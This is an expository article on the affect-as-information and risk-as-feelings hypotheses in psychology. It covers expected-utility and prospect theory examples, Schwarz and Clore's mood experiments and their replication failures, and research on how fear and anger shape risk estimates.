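# Affect-as-Information and Risk-as-Feelings: How Emotion Shapes Decisions about Risk

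## What are the two hypotheses, and what view of choice do they challenge?

Affect-as-information and risk-as-feelings are two psychological hypotheses about how emotion affects judgement and choice. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore introduced affect-as-information in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They proposed that people treat their current feelings, sometimes including irrelevant ones, as evidence about whatever they are judging. George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and colleagues proposed risk-as-feelings in *Risk as Feelings* (2001). They argued that fear and worry about a risk have causes of their own and can diverge from a person's considered assessment of that risk, and that when this happens the feelings often drive behaviour.

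Suppose a woman has to get to a wedding 600 miles away. She knows that flying is safer than driving, but she drives because flying frightens her and driving does not. She need not have a phobia. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that ordinary people strongly fear plane crashes, which they recognise as highly unlikely, and feel little about car accidents, which are more likely. The woman is acting against her own accurate beliefs about the danger, which is hard to explain with the theories of choice that economists and psychologists mostly used in the late twentieth century.

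### Choice as a weighing of consequences

Loewenstein and colleagues call those theories consequentialist. The word has another use in ethics, but here it means only that people choose by assessing the possible consequences of their options: how good or bad each outcome would be, and how likely it is. The best-known version is expected utility theory. The utility of an outcome is a number for how strongly a person prefers it. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, with each one weighted by its probability:

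EU = Σ p(x) · u(x)

Here x is a possible outcome, p(x) is its probability if the person takes the option, u(x) is its utility, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. A person who follows the theory chooses the option with the highest total.

A courier can decide whether to insure a van by comparing expected utilities. The courier owns $10,000 in all, including the $7,500 van, which has a 10% chance of being stolen this year. In this example, the utility of each outcome is the square root of the courier's total wealth. The square root rises more slowly as wealth grows, which fits Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 point, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, that each further coin is worth less to people as they get richer. Without insurance, the courier has a 90% chance of keeping $10,000 (utility 100) and a 10% chance of being left with $2,500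 (utility 50), so the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. A $900 policy that pays for a new van leaves the courier with $9,100 whether or not the van is stolen, for a utility of about 95.4. The courier therefore buys the policy, even though the average loss from theft is only $750. The courier would pay at most $975, which leaves $9,025, whose square root is exactly 95.

Nothing in this calculation depends on how the courier feels while reading the policy.

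Philosophers mostly treat expected utility as an account of how people ought to choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on its rivals still describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing good means to one's ends. Classical economists often used it to describe how people do choose. The two hypotheses challenge only this descriptive use, because evidence that fear affects people's choices doesn't refute a theory of how they should choose.

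Evidence against the formula as a description of how people choose had accumulated long before 2001, and researchers usually responded by modifying it. The most influential modification is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They replaced total wealth with gains and losses measured from a reference point, and each probability with a decision weight, so that the sum becomes Σ w(p) · v(x). The function w reflects how people typically overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Suppose the courier gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.17 and, for simplicity, that every lost dollar counts the same. Going without insurance then scores as a loss of 0.17 × $7,500 = $1,275, and the courier will pay up to that much for a policy.

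Regret theories modify expected utility differently. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), David Bell suggested that expected utility appears to fail because money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome. A person who learns afterwards that another option would have turned out better feels a sense of loss, and may give up some money in advance to avoid it. If the courier has no insurance and a theft occurs, the courier has less money and also thinks, "I should have bought the policy". If that thought takes 10 points off the utility of the outcome, going without insurance has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, and the most the courier will pay for insurance rises from $975 to $1,164.

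Theories that include regret treat emotion as one more consequence of a choice. The courier predicts a future feeling, puts a number on it and weights it by its probability, like any other outcome. Loewenstein and colleagues object that even these theories still model the decision as a cognitive process. The theories treat the feelings a person has at the moment of choosing as what Loewenstein and colleagues call "epiphenomenal", meaning that the situation produces them but they don't affect the decision.

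A defender of the consequentialist view could explain in several ways why the woman drives to the wedding. She may overrate the chance of a crash, find death in a plane much worse than death in a car, or expect two hours of terror in her seat and count them against flying. The last explanation is a good one and must apply to many fearful flyers, since terror is unpleasant and a person may sensibly choose to avoid it. The dispute is about people it doesn't explain, who have taken the terror into account, still think flying is the better choice, and drive anyway.

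### The vocabulary of feelings

Affect is the general word for feeling states, including both moods and emotions. A mood is diffuse and lasting and is not about anything in particular, like low spirits during a rainy week. An emotion is shorter and stronger and has an object, like fear of a dog running towards you. Schwarz and Clore (2003) observe in *Mood as Information* that people are "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something. A mood carries little information beyond whether things are good or bad. An emotion is more specific because it comes with an appraisal, an interpretation of the situation. In an example from Schwarz (2010), *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, anger and sadness can both follow a loss, but an angry person holds somebody responsible for it.

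Psychologists also describe feelings along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, with contentment at one end and gloom at the other. Arousal is how activated the person is. Gloom and panic are both unpleasant, but panic involves more arousal, such as a racing heart.

Affect can also be integral, meaning that it comes from what a person is judging or deciding about, or incidental, meaning that it comes from something else. Schwarz gives the example of Tom, who has pleasant feelings when he sees Susan. If Susan causes them, they are integral, and Tom does well to consult them in at least some of his judgements of her. But they may be incidental feelings caused by the sunshine, in which case they carry no information about her. Tom may not know which is the cause, because people notice their feelings more readily than the source of those feelings, and they tend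 to assume that a feeling is about whatever they are attending to. Psychologists call it misattribution when Tom mistakes the effect of the sunshine for a response to Susan.

Loewenstein and colleagues also distinguish anticipatory emotions from anticipated ones. An anticipatory emotion is felt now, at the prospect of a risk, such as the dread in the woman's stomach as she looks at the airline's booking page. An anticipated emotion is one she expects to feel once she knows the outcome, such as regret if a traffic jam makes her miss the ceremony. She can predict that regret calmly. Regret theories concern anticipated emotions, while risk-as-feelings is mainly about anticipatory ones.

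A study of emotion can easily end up being about anticipated feelings, as research on good moods shows. The psychologist Alice Isen and her colleagues put people in a good mood with small gifts, such as a bag of candy, and then offered them gambles. The happy participants were generally more optimistic about their chances of winning, yet much less willing to bet. Isen's explanation was that they did not want a loss to spoil their mood. Loewenstein and colleagues count this as fully consequentialist reasoning, because the participants are moved by the prospect of losing their good mood rather than by the mood itself.

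### Zajonc and the primacy of affect

Both hypotheses grew partly out of an argument about whether feeling or thought comes first. In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), the social psychologist Robert Zajonc attacked the assumption, then shared by most psychologists, that people must know something about a thing before they can like or dislike it. On that assumption, the mind picks out the thing's features, weighs them, and only then produces a feeling. Zajonc argued that people can like or fear something before they know precisely what it is. He proposed that affect comes from a system partly independent of the one that recognises and categorises things.

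Zajonc gave the example of a rabbit that meets a snake. The rabbit has no time to study the snake's fangs and infer how likely an attack is. To escape, it has to run before it knows that the movement in the grass is a snake. Zajonc thought that human decisions, too, were often less deliberate than people like to believe. People buy the car they like and then find reasons to give friends who ask about it. Quite often, he wrote, "I decided in favor of X" means only "I liked X". As evidence, he cited experiments in which people showed reliable preferences among items even though they could not tell which ones they had seen before.

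Zajonc admitted that the evidence for this bold thesis was scanty. He restricted it to the simple reactions behind approach and avoidance, and set aside emotions such as anger, guilt and shame. He also granted that the earliest reaction is crude and vague, and that later thought can bring new feelings. A few years later he described the article as "rather speculative" and stated the claim more mildly, saying that affect and cognition ordinarily work together but that affect can arise without a prior cognitive process.

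Schwarz and Clore took from this debate an interest in feelings themselves, but they did not adopt all of Zajonc's position. Schwarz heard Zajonc present the hypothesis at the University of Mannheim and thought it did not describe the process specifically enough. His own account includes an inference, and he contrasts it with Zajonc's subtitle, *Preferences Need No Inferences*. Someone could accept both accounts, because Zajonc's claim is chiefly about how a feeling arises, whereas Schwarz and Clore's inference comes afterwards, when a person who already has the feeling draws a conclusion from it. Loewenstein and colleagues borrowed more directly from Zajonc, citing his work to support their claim that a risk can produce fear with little or no thought in between.

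### What each hypothesis claims

Affect-as-information began with a question about life satisfaction rather than risk. Schwarz had noticed that his life looked better on some days than on others although nothing important had changed, and the 1983 experiments tested whether people's judgements of their lives depend on their mood at the time. The existing explanation was that a good mood brings happy memories to mind, and these make the judgement more favourable. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people use the mood itself. Faced with a large, vague question such as "How satisfied am I with my life?", they in effect ask "How do I feel about this?" and take their present feeling as the answer, though not necessarily consciously. They rely on the feeling only while it seems relevant, and stop if they trace it to an unrelated source, such as the weather. This condition also resolved a puzzle in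 Clore's earlier theory of attraction, which held that people come to like whoever is around when good things happen to them. Clore had wondered why, in that case, we "don't all end up falling in love with the paymaster". The answer is that people who trace their good feeling to being paid don't treat it as a feeling about the paymaster.

The risk-as-feelings hypothesis began with risky choices that consequentialist theories failed to describe. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that people assess risks roughly as those theories say, by probability and severity, but add that people also react to risks with worry, fear, dread or anxiety. Fear depends heavily on how vividly a person can picture the outcome, how soon it might happen and what the person has been through before, all of which have little or no effect on a sober estimate of the danger. Feelings and assessments usually agree and guide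 the decision together. When they conflict, feelings often have the greater influence on what the person does. The hypothesis therefore allows for a person acting against what she herself regards as the best course, which the expected utility formula cannot express.

The two hypotheses are compatible, and Loewenstein and colleagues cite Schwarz and Clore's findings as evidence for part of their own model. But they depart from the consequentialist view at different points. Affect-as-information concerns what goes into a judgement. If the woman with the wedding invitation takes her fear as evidence about flying, she should judge the plane to be dangerous, but less so if she realises that her nerves come from the disaster film she watched last night. Her decision to drive then follows from that judgement. Risk-as-feelings also covers the case in which her estimate of the danger never changes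 but she drives anyway. Schwarz and Clore's account allows for this case but was not designed to explain it.

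## How can a mood act as evidence in a judgement?

A student answers the phone on a wet spring afternoon, and a stranger asks how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, on a scale from one to ten. To answer properly, she would have to think about her friends, health, money and coursework, decide what counts as good in each case, and combine it all into one number. Yet people usually answer within a few seconds, and the affect-as-information hypothesis describes how they might do it.

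The student takes a short cut by consulting how she feels, and she feels rather low. Because she happens to be thinking about her life, she treats the low feeling as a response to it. Most of the hypothesis depends on this step, which Schwarz and Clore connect with what the psychologist Tory Higgins called the aboutness principle. She says "five", when on another day she would have said "seven", and she doesn't notice that the rain affected her answer.

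If something draws a student's attention to the rain, she has to find another way to judge how her life is going. Schwarz and Clore describe this using two terms from Harold Kelley's work on how people explain events. Discounting means giving a possible cause less weight because another cause would explain the same effect. A student who blames the rain for her low spirits should therefore discount them as evidence about her life. Augmentation means giving a cause more weight because the effect appeared despite something working against it. A student who feels low on a sunny day should therefore conclude that something really is wrong.

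People make this kind of error more easily with moods than with emotions, because moods have no obvious object. Schwarz reports that asking people to label their feelings with specific emotion words can stop those feelings from influencing unrelated judgements, because searching for the right word makes people think about what caused the feeling. Experimenters who check too carefully that they have produced a mood may therefore cancel the effect they are looking for.

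### Mood or memory?

When Schwarz and Clore began their work, the leading explanation of mood effects was mood-congruent memory, the tendency to recall things that match one's current mood. Gordon Bower described memory as a network in which a mood activates memories of the same tone, and Isen and her colleagues had suggested something similar. On this account, the student in the rain thinks of the exam she failed and the friend who stopped calling, whereas in sunshine she would have thought of last week's party. She then judges her life reasonably, but from an unrepresentative sample of it. Her mood affects which facts she considers, but she doesn't use the mood itself as evidence.

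Both accounts predict that happy people will rate their lives more highly than sad people, so an experimenter can't decide between them just by changing people's moods. Schwarz and Clore instead changed what people believed about the cause of their mood, while leaving the mood itself unchanged. Suppose the student is told that the room she is sitting in makes people gloomy. If her answer rests on her memories, as Bower's account holds, this should make no difference, because she still failed the exam. If it rests on her feeling, as Schwarz and Clore proposed, she should discount the feeling and rate her life more highly. Their account therefore predicts that the gap between happy and sad people will shrink when people can attribute their mood to something irrelevant, while Bower's predicts that it will stay the same.

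The test does not fully rule out the memory explanation. Schwarz and Clore later wrote that people also stop relying on thoughts once they realise that an earlier task brought those thoughts to mind. A student who blames the room for her mood might therefore distrust her gloomy thoughts too, and give a higher rating even if she had been judging from memories. But the memory accounts of the time did not include this rule, so a memory theorist would have to add it.

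### The soundproofed room

For their first experiment, Schwarz and Clore needed something that people would believe could affect their mood gradually and in either direction. They considered placebo pills and a story about ions in the air, then chose a small, dark room in Clore's basement laboratory at the University of Illinois. The room still had sound insulation on its walls from an earlier researcher's hearing experiments.

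The participants were 61 psychology students, who came in groups of two or three for what they believed was a study of memory for sounds. The experimenter told some of them that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed in the room, told others that earlier participants had felt elated and "kind of high", and told the rest nothing about the room. Everyone listened to short sequences of piano notes. Then, while supposedly waiting for a memory test, they helped with a "life-event inventory" by describing something that had recently made them feel really good or really bad. They had up to 20 minutes and were instructed to relive the event in their minds. Afterwards they rated their lives and their current mood.

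Two kinds of event and three stories about the room made six cells. A seventh group, the controls, heard nothing about the room and answered the questions before describing any event. With 61 students in seven groups, there were only eight or nine people in each. Schwarz gives the results in detail in *Stimmung als Information* (1987), a German book whose title means "mood as information". These were the average ratings of life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 11:

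| Event described | Told that the room makes people tense | Told nothing about the room | Told that the room makes people elated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Sad | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

Students who described a sad event and had nothing to blame for their mood rated their lives 5.7. Those who could blame the room gave a rating of 8.6, close to the control group's 8.9 and not significantly different from the ratings of students who had described happy events. The result is striking because Schwarz and Clore had deliberately designed the experiment to favour Bower's account. These students had just spent up to 20 minutes going over something painful, yet it barely affected how they rated their lives once they had another explanation for feeling bad.

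*Stimmung als Information* reports that the stories about the room did not affect students' mood ratings. This counts against the possibility that the warning about the room helped students brace themselves and so feel less bad. The stories also did not affect how unpleasant the events were, judging by ratings of a random half of the descriptions. The students had similar memories and moods, but differed in what they could blame for their moods.

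The evidence for augmentation is weaker. Sad students who believed the room should have elated them gave the lowest satisfaction ratings, as the theory predicts, but the drop from 5.7 to 4.4 was not statistically significant. Schwarz, both alone and with Clore, later wrote of having obtained discounting and augmentation effects, as if the evidence for both were equally strong. The students also rated how far the room and their own thoughts had caused their mood, as a check on whether the stories had worked. Their answers varied so much that none of the expected differences was significant. We can therefore only infer from the satisfaction ratings that the sad students blamed the room.

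Schwarz and two colleagues had more success with augmentation in a 1985 experiment on a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by frightening people. They gave participants a pill along with the message. The message had no effect on the attitudes of people who thought the pill was making them agitated, but it had more effect than usual on people who thought the pill was a tranquilliser. Someone who feels afraid even though they think they have taken a tranquilliser has reason to think the danger is serious.

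### The telephone survey

Schwarz and Clore worried that the room experiment looked artificial, so they repeated the test using the weather. Interviewers rang 93 numbers chosen at random from the student directory and spoke to whoever answered. Nine people declined, leaving 84 participants. The interviewers made the sunny calls on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell, and the rainy calls several days into the cold, wet weather that followed.

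The interviewer pretended to be calling from Chicago, which made it natural to ask about the weather. In a third of the calls she did not mention it. In another third she asked in passing, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In the remainder she said that the study was about how the weather affects people's mood. Two kinds of weather and three kinds of introduction made six cells of about 14 people. The interviewer then asked how happy people were with their lives, how much they wanted to change them, how satisfied they were and, last of all, how happy they felt at that moment. The average ratings of life satisfaction, from 1 to 10, were:

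| Weather | Not mentioned | Mentioned in passing | Given as the topic of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 6.57 | 6.79 | 7.21 |
| Rainy | 4.86 | 6.71 | 7.07 |

People were much less satisfied with their lives on rainy days than on sunny days, but the difference almost disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather. Whether or not she mentioned it, people reported a worse mood on rainy days (5.4, against 7.5 on sunny days). Those who were reminded of the weather still felt low, but they no longer treated that feeling as evidence about their lives.

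Five of the six averages lie between 6.5 and 7.3. The exception is the average for about 14 people who answered the phone in the rain and heard nothing about the weather, so the survey's support for the hypothesis depends on that group.

In both experiments, attribution mattered only for bad moods. Neither telling happy students that the room was elating nor mentioning the sunshine made them discount their happiness. Schwarz and Clore's first explanation was that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so only a bad mood calls for an explanation. Another possible explanation is wishful thinking: people like to think well of their lives, and accept an excuse for their mood only when it helps them do so. *Stimmung als Information* argues against this from the room experiment. A wishful thinker who felt bad in a supposedly elating room should have ignored the room, yet these students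 rated their lives lower, if anything, than students who had been told nothing about it. But that difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against wishful thinking.

The book also mentions a more mundane explanation, that the room experiment may not have put students in an unusually good mood that they could explain away. Students who described happy events were barely happier than the controls, at 5.5 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale, while those who described sad events scored 3.7.

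### Disputes about the mechanism

Later work applied the idea to feelings that are neither moods nor emotions, and one of these experiments separates feelings from memories more cleanly than the room experiment did. In 1991 Schwarz and his colleagues asked people to recall either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who recalled many thought themselves less assertive, even though they had more examples to go on. Finding so many was hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many to find. When they could blame the difficulty on background music, they stopped treating it as evidence, and recalling more examples led to higher ratings.

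Leonard Martin and his colleagues accepted that moods are informative but denied that a good mood always counts in favour of what is being judged. In one experiment, happy people rated a sad story less favourably than sad people did, presumably because they took their cheerfulness as a sign that the story had failed to sadden them. Schwarz and Clore reply that happy readers still took their mood as a sign that the story was pleasant, but judged it by a different standard, since pleasantness is a fault in a sad story.

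Martin and his colleagues showed the same thing for behaviour in another experiment, in which they asked happy and sad people to list birds. When people had to consider whether they were satisfied with their progress, the happy ones concluded that they were and stopped, while the sad ones carried on. The happy ones carried on and the sad ones stopped when they instead had to consider whether they were enjoying the task.

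Both sides can explain all of this, and their dispute over whether the mood or the standard changes its meaning seems to be largely about wording. Martin's results still mattered to the theory in practice, because they show that nobody can predict which way a mood will shift a person's judgement without knowing what question the person is answering. Schwarz made this one of the theory's postulates in 2010, though the 1983 version had not emphasised it.

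Joseph Forgas raised a different objection. He thought the hypothesis required people to consciously attribute their feelings to whatever they were judging, and since the experiments all involved irrelevant feelings, he concluded that using feelings as information could only be a mistake. Schwarz replies that people treat a feeling as relevant by default and need conscious thought only to discount it. He cites an experiment by Matthias Siemer and Rainer Reisenzein in which moods influenced judgements more when people were short of time. If people first had to work out where a feeling came from, hurrying them should have weakened its influence.

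Schwarz argues that Forgas confuses a method with a theory in charging that relying on feelings is always a mistake. Experimenters use irrelevant feelings because a relevant feeling is hard to separate from the facts that produced it. Outside the laboratory, many feelings come from the thing being judged, like Tom's pleasure when Susan is the cause of it, and these are worth consulting. But according to the hypothesis, people use feelings with an unrelated cause in the same way, and in those cases Forgas's criticism is fair.

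### Later tests of the founding experiments

The weather result became famous partly because it matches what most people believe about themselves, but the effect is suspiciously large. When the interviewer did not mention the weather, rain lowered life satisfaction by 1.7 points out of ten. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, compares this with the gap of about 1.5 points on the same scale between people who married and people who lost a spouse in the past year.

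Researchers often express such a difference as a standardised effect size, or d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. With Simonsohn's estimate of the spread, the weather effect is about 1.0. Small studies are prone to producing such large estimates because, with 14 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.75 to count as statistically significant. If the true effect is much smaller, a study of that size will usually miss it, and any significant result will exaggerate it.

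Much larger samples have not reproduced the result. Simonsohn describes the effect of the weather on life satisfaction as basically zero in an Australian household survey with 90,000 observations. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no effect in a sample of about a million Americans. *Can sunshine make you happier* (Dolan, 2025) describes a massive Chinese dataset in which people reported slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days. There may therefore be a small effect that only a huge dataset can detect, but it would be much smaller than 1.7 points.

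Simonsohn has two answers to the obvious defence that Schwarz and Clore used the first sunny days after months of grey, which should have a greater effect than another sunny day in summer. First, if the arrival of spring were responsible, people should have been unusually satisfied on the sunny days. Instead, they were unusually dissatisfied on the rainy days, which came several days into a wet spell and so resembled the days just before them. The second answer seems stronger to me because it does not depend on a small group of students. Lucas and Lawless checked whether the weather mattered more when it was unusual for the season or different from the preceding days, and found that it did not.

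Simonsohn also considers whether the Australians had already attributed their mood to something else, since they answered many other questions before the one about life satisfaction. He replies that the Illinois students had experienced the day's weather for hours before the phone call, and had presumably judged many other things by then.

In a 2013 email to Simonsohn, Schwarz objected that the original experiment was about the misattribution of mood, not about weather or life satisfaction, and that the later surveys did not measure mood. This is a good defence of the theory. If rain does not make people less satisfied with their lives, mood may have no effect on their answers, or rain may have little effect on their mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *The mysterious inefficacy of weather*, supports the second explanation, noting that studies have largely failed to detect an effect of weather on mood.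 But this makes the 1983 survey harder to explain, because mood in that survey was two points lower on rainy days. Simonsohn himself says that the failure of the weather result does not make the theory wrong. Schwarz and Clore declined several invitations to comment in his article.

Experiments that change people's mood directly avoid this ambiguity. Yap, Anusic and Wortman (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, reported nine of them, some close copies of earlier studies and others looser variations, with roughly 120 to 400 people in each. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction, and the significant effects were much smaller than those in the earlier research. These results are stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the weather surveys, because the experiments test the link between mood and judgement directly. They leave room for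 a small effect, which would be compatible with the hypothesis, but they suggest that mood has little influence on how people judge their lives.

Ulrich Schimmack reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, on the Replication Index blog. Schwarz and Fritz Strack had argued that people asked about their lives are likely to rely on their current mood. Schimmack objects that the experiments they cited for mood effects all came from Schwarz's own research, and that some were very small. One compared the life satisfaction of 12 students in a pleasant room with that of 10 in an unpleasant one. He adds that an experiment that makes mood unusually prominent can show that people may use it, but not that they normally do.

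His other argument is that moods come and go, so if people relied on them heavily, their answers would change a great deal from one month to the next. Yet scores on life satisfaction questionnaires with several questions correlate above 0.8 over a month, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Answers to single questions are less stable. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports a correlation of only 0.62 between two answers to the same question within an hour. He also reports estimates that between two thirds and three quarters of the variation in such answers is reliable. That leaves at most a third for all momentary influences, including mood, careless answers and misread questions.

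Some evidence does link mood to judgement. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* repeatedly asked people about their feelings and satisfaction in daily life, and found that current feelings correlated with judgements of satisfaction. The paper acknowledges that a common cause, or a habit of answering questions in a certain way, could produce this correlation. Schwarz also cites an analysis of 26 countries in which share prices were more likely to rise when it was sunny in the city with the main stock exchange. He presumes that sunshine made investors more optimistic, but the analysis did not measure anyone's mood, and his explanation fits poorly with the evidence that weather hardly affects mood.

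A defender of the theory could say that life satisfaction was a poor test of the mechanism. The theory holds that feelings matter less when people have other relevant information, and most people know a good deal about their own lives. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the large effects on life satisfaction that Schwarz and Clore reported in 1983 harder to explain. If it is right, mood might have stronger effects on judgements for which people have less information, such as the estimates of risk that Clore later studied with Karen Gasper.

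### From what people think to how they think

Schwarz and Clore also had to revise part of their own theory. They had proposed that bad moods have a "directive" function, meaning that they direct attention to possible causes of the mood. If so, a person in an unexplained bad mood should have less attention for anything else. Herbert Bless, Gerd Bohner, Schwarz and Strack tested this by giving happy and sad people either strong or weak arguments for a position. They expected the sad people to be too preoccupied to notice whether the arguments were strong or weak.

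They found the opposite. Only strong arguments persuaded the sad people, which means they were following the reasoning. Happy people found both kinds moderately persuasive. Schwarz and Clore concede that their first account of the directive function was "off the mark".

In his 1990 chapter *Feelings as information*, Schwarz proposed that moods inform people about their situation as well as about the thing they are judging. A bad mood suggests that something is wrong, so people think carefully and attend to details, whereas a good mood suggests that all is well, so they rely on habits and general knowledge. This gave him a new explanation of why attribution had mattered only for bad moods in 1983. Working out where a feeling comes from takes careful thought, which sad people are more inclined to give. The difference in how happy and sad people think disappears when they realise that their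 mood has an unrelated source, so the logic of discounting applies here too.

An early version of this idea also suggested that happy people were unable or unwilling to think hard, but Schwarz later dropped that suggestion. Bless, Clore and their colleagues had people listen to a story about a restaurant visit while working on a concentration test. Happy people relied on their general knowledge of what happens in restaurants and often "remembered" typical events that weren't in the story. But they did better than sad people on the test. They could concentrate when the task required it, and relying on general knowledge left them more attention for the test.

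In *How emotions inform judgment and regulate thought*, Clore and Huntsinger (2007) argue that affect serves as information about the value of whatever is in a person's mind, including their own thoughts and inclinations. A good mood encourages people to trust these thoughts and inclinations, while a bad mood gives them reason to doubt them. On this account, happy people often rely on stereotypes and first impressions because those are often what comes to mind first.

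The two accounts make different predictions when someone's first inclination is to be careful. If people take a good mood mainly as a sign that their situation is safe, a cheerful accountant should be more inclined to skim the figures. If they take it as approval of whatever they are already inclined to do, a cheerful accountant who is inclined to check every line should do so more readily. Clore supported the second account in a 2013 award address to the Association for Psychological Science, saying that the connection between affect and thinking is malleable, not fixed as researchers had previously assumed. He developed this position with Jeffrey Huntsinger and Linda Isbell.

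## How do feelings change estimates of how risky something is?

Few people know how many Americans die of strokes each year, so most people asked for a number have to guess. Because they have much less information than when they rate their own lives, mood may influence their answer more.

In classic experiments published in 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had 557 participants read short stories written like newspaper reports and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. Those who read a distressing story about a death gave higher estimates than those who read a cheerful one, even for risks unrelated to the story.

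The rise in unrelated estimates is the important finding. Suppose a student reads about a man who dies in a house fire. If the story influences her by making fires easier to imagine, she should raise her estimate of deaths from fire but not from leukaemia. If it influences her by making her feel bad, she should raise both, which is closer to what Johnson and Tversky found. But their findings don't show how feeling bad raised the estimates. Bower's memory account could also explain the results, since a gloomy student might recall all sorts of illnesses and accidents.

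### Anxiety as evidence of danger

To separate the two accounts, an experimenter has to change what people believe causes their feelings, as Schwarz and Clore did with the room and the weather. Karen Gasper and Clore did this for risk in *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998). People estimated risks, and some had a reason to attribute their anxiety to something irrelevant. If people treat anxiety as evidence of danger, those who had this reason should give lower estimates.

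The effect of feelings on risk estimates is the closest link between affect-as-information and risk. Johnson and Tversky showed that a bad feeling raises people's estimates of risk, and Gasper and Clore tested whether those estimates depend on what people think the feeling is about.

Gasper and Clore distinguished state anxiety, which is how anxious someone feels at the moment, from trait anxiety, which is how anxious that person tends to be in general. In their first experiment, attributing anxiety to an irrelevant source lowered the risk estimates of people with low trait anxiety, but not of people with high trait anxiety. A second experiment suggested that, more broadly, this kind of explanation weakens a feeling's influence only when the feeling is unusual for the person. People who are often anxious therefore keep treating their anxiety as informative even when they have another explanation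 for it.

Habitually anxious people apparently regard their anxiety as relevant to the question, which is why they don't discount it by default. In a third experiment, Gasper and Clore changed whether people assumed that facts or feelings were the proper basis for the judgement. When people assumed that they should go by the facts, attributing their mood to something else reduced its effect, however anxious they were in general. Anxious people were therefore able to discount their anxiety. This makes it less likely that they simply don't believe something else caused their mood, although someone who feels anxious in every room has good reason to doubt that a particular room is to blame.

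If that is right, how you reassure someone matters. A habitually anxious patient who is told that the waiting room makes everybody nervous may still think her operation is dangerous. Asking her to judge the risk from the surgeon's figures might work better.

### Fear, anger and the appraisal-tendency framework

Johnson and Tversky, like most researchers at the time, compared good feelings with bad ones. In *Beyond valence*, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2000) objected that theories of affect and judgement, including affect-as-information, based their predictions only on valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. On such theories, fear, anger and sadness should all make people more pessimistic, because all three are unpleasant. Lerner and Keltner found this implausible, since one would expect a frightened leader to make different decisions from an angry one.

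Their alternative, the appraisal-tendency framework, draws on work by Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth, who had people recall emotional experiences and rate the events on six dimensions: pleasantness, certainty, control, responsibility, how much the event held their attention, and how much effort it seemed to require. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they differ sharply in certainty and control. Frightened people are unsure what will happen and think circumstances will decide it, while angry people are sure what happened, think people control such events, and blame somebody else.

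Lerner and Keltner proposed that an emotion inclines people to see new situations in the same terms as the one that caused it, even when the two are unrelated. They call this inclination an appraisal tendency. It should affect estimates of risk because people also judge hazards by certainty and control. Paul Slovic and others had found that hazards seem riskier to people who think them poorly understood or beyond an individual's control.

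Imagine two commuters. One is still shaking because a van has just missed her, and the other is furious because a colleague took credit for her work. If someone asks them how likely a train crash is, the frightened commuter should give a higher figure than usual, because the world seems unpredictable to her. The angry commuter should give a lower one, because events seem predictable to her and under human control. A theory based on valence predicts that both figures will be higher than usual, because both emotions are negative.

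The framework may extend affect-as-information rather than compete with it. Lerner and Keltner suggest that people might use their present sense of certainty and control as information, just as the students in the rain used their low spirits. But they also predict that an emotion will stop influencing unrelated judgements once the problem behind it has been dealt with, even if the person still feels it. This doesn't obviously follow from affect-as-information. In an experiment by Julie Goldberg, Lerner and Philip Tetlock, anger about a crime made people more punitive in unrelated cases only when the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality.

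Lerner and Keltner first tested the framework on risk in a questionnaire study of 97 students at the University of California. They measured how prone each student was to fear and to anger, with items such as "Other drivers on the road infuriate me". The students then completed Johnson and Tversky's questionnaire, in which they estimated annual US deaths from 12 causes, including floods, strokes and brain cancer. As a guide, the questionnaire gave the figure for car accidents, 50,000.

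Students who were prone to fear also tended to be prone to anger, with a correlation of 0.48. Lerner and Keltner therefore used a regression to estimate how each emotion was related to the students' risk estimates while holding the other emotion constant. More fearful students expected more deaths (t = 2.39) and angrier students expected fewer (t = −2.00). In a sample of this size, t has to reach about 1.99 in either direction to be statistically significant. The result for anger barely met that threshold, and this result distinguishes the framework from theories based on valence.

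This kind of study can't show that the emotions caused the estimates. Fearful students might have lived through more danger and drawn reasonable conclusions from it. Lerner and Keltner reply that, according to other research, anger-prone people are the ones who lead risky lives. If so, experience should have made the angry students more pessimistic, not less.

*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported four more studies. One measured choices as well as feelings, using a well-known problem in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme is certain to save 200 people. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Among 75 students, fearful people tended to prefer the certain option and angry people were more willing to gamble, whether the problem described the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost.

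In another of the studies, 601 students compared their own chances of experiencing 26 events, such as having a heart attack before the age of 50 or marrying someone wealthy, with their peers' chances. Fearful students were relatively pessimistic, while angry students were optimistic and resembled happy students more than fearful ones. In a further study of 118 students, the difference between fear and anger was much greater for ambiguous events than for events that were clearly controllable and certain, or clearly neither. This fits the framework, because mood can affect judgement more when an event can be read in different ways.

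The fourth study induced fear or anger instead of measuring people's general tendency to feel them, and it produced the same opposing pattern. People's sense of control helped explain the difference.

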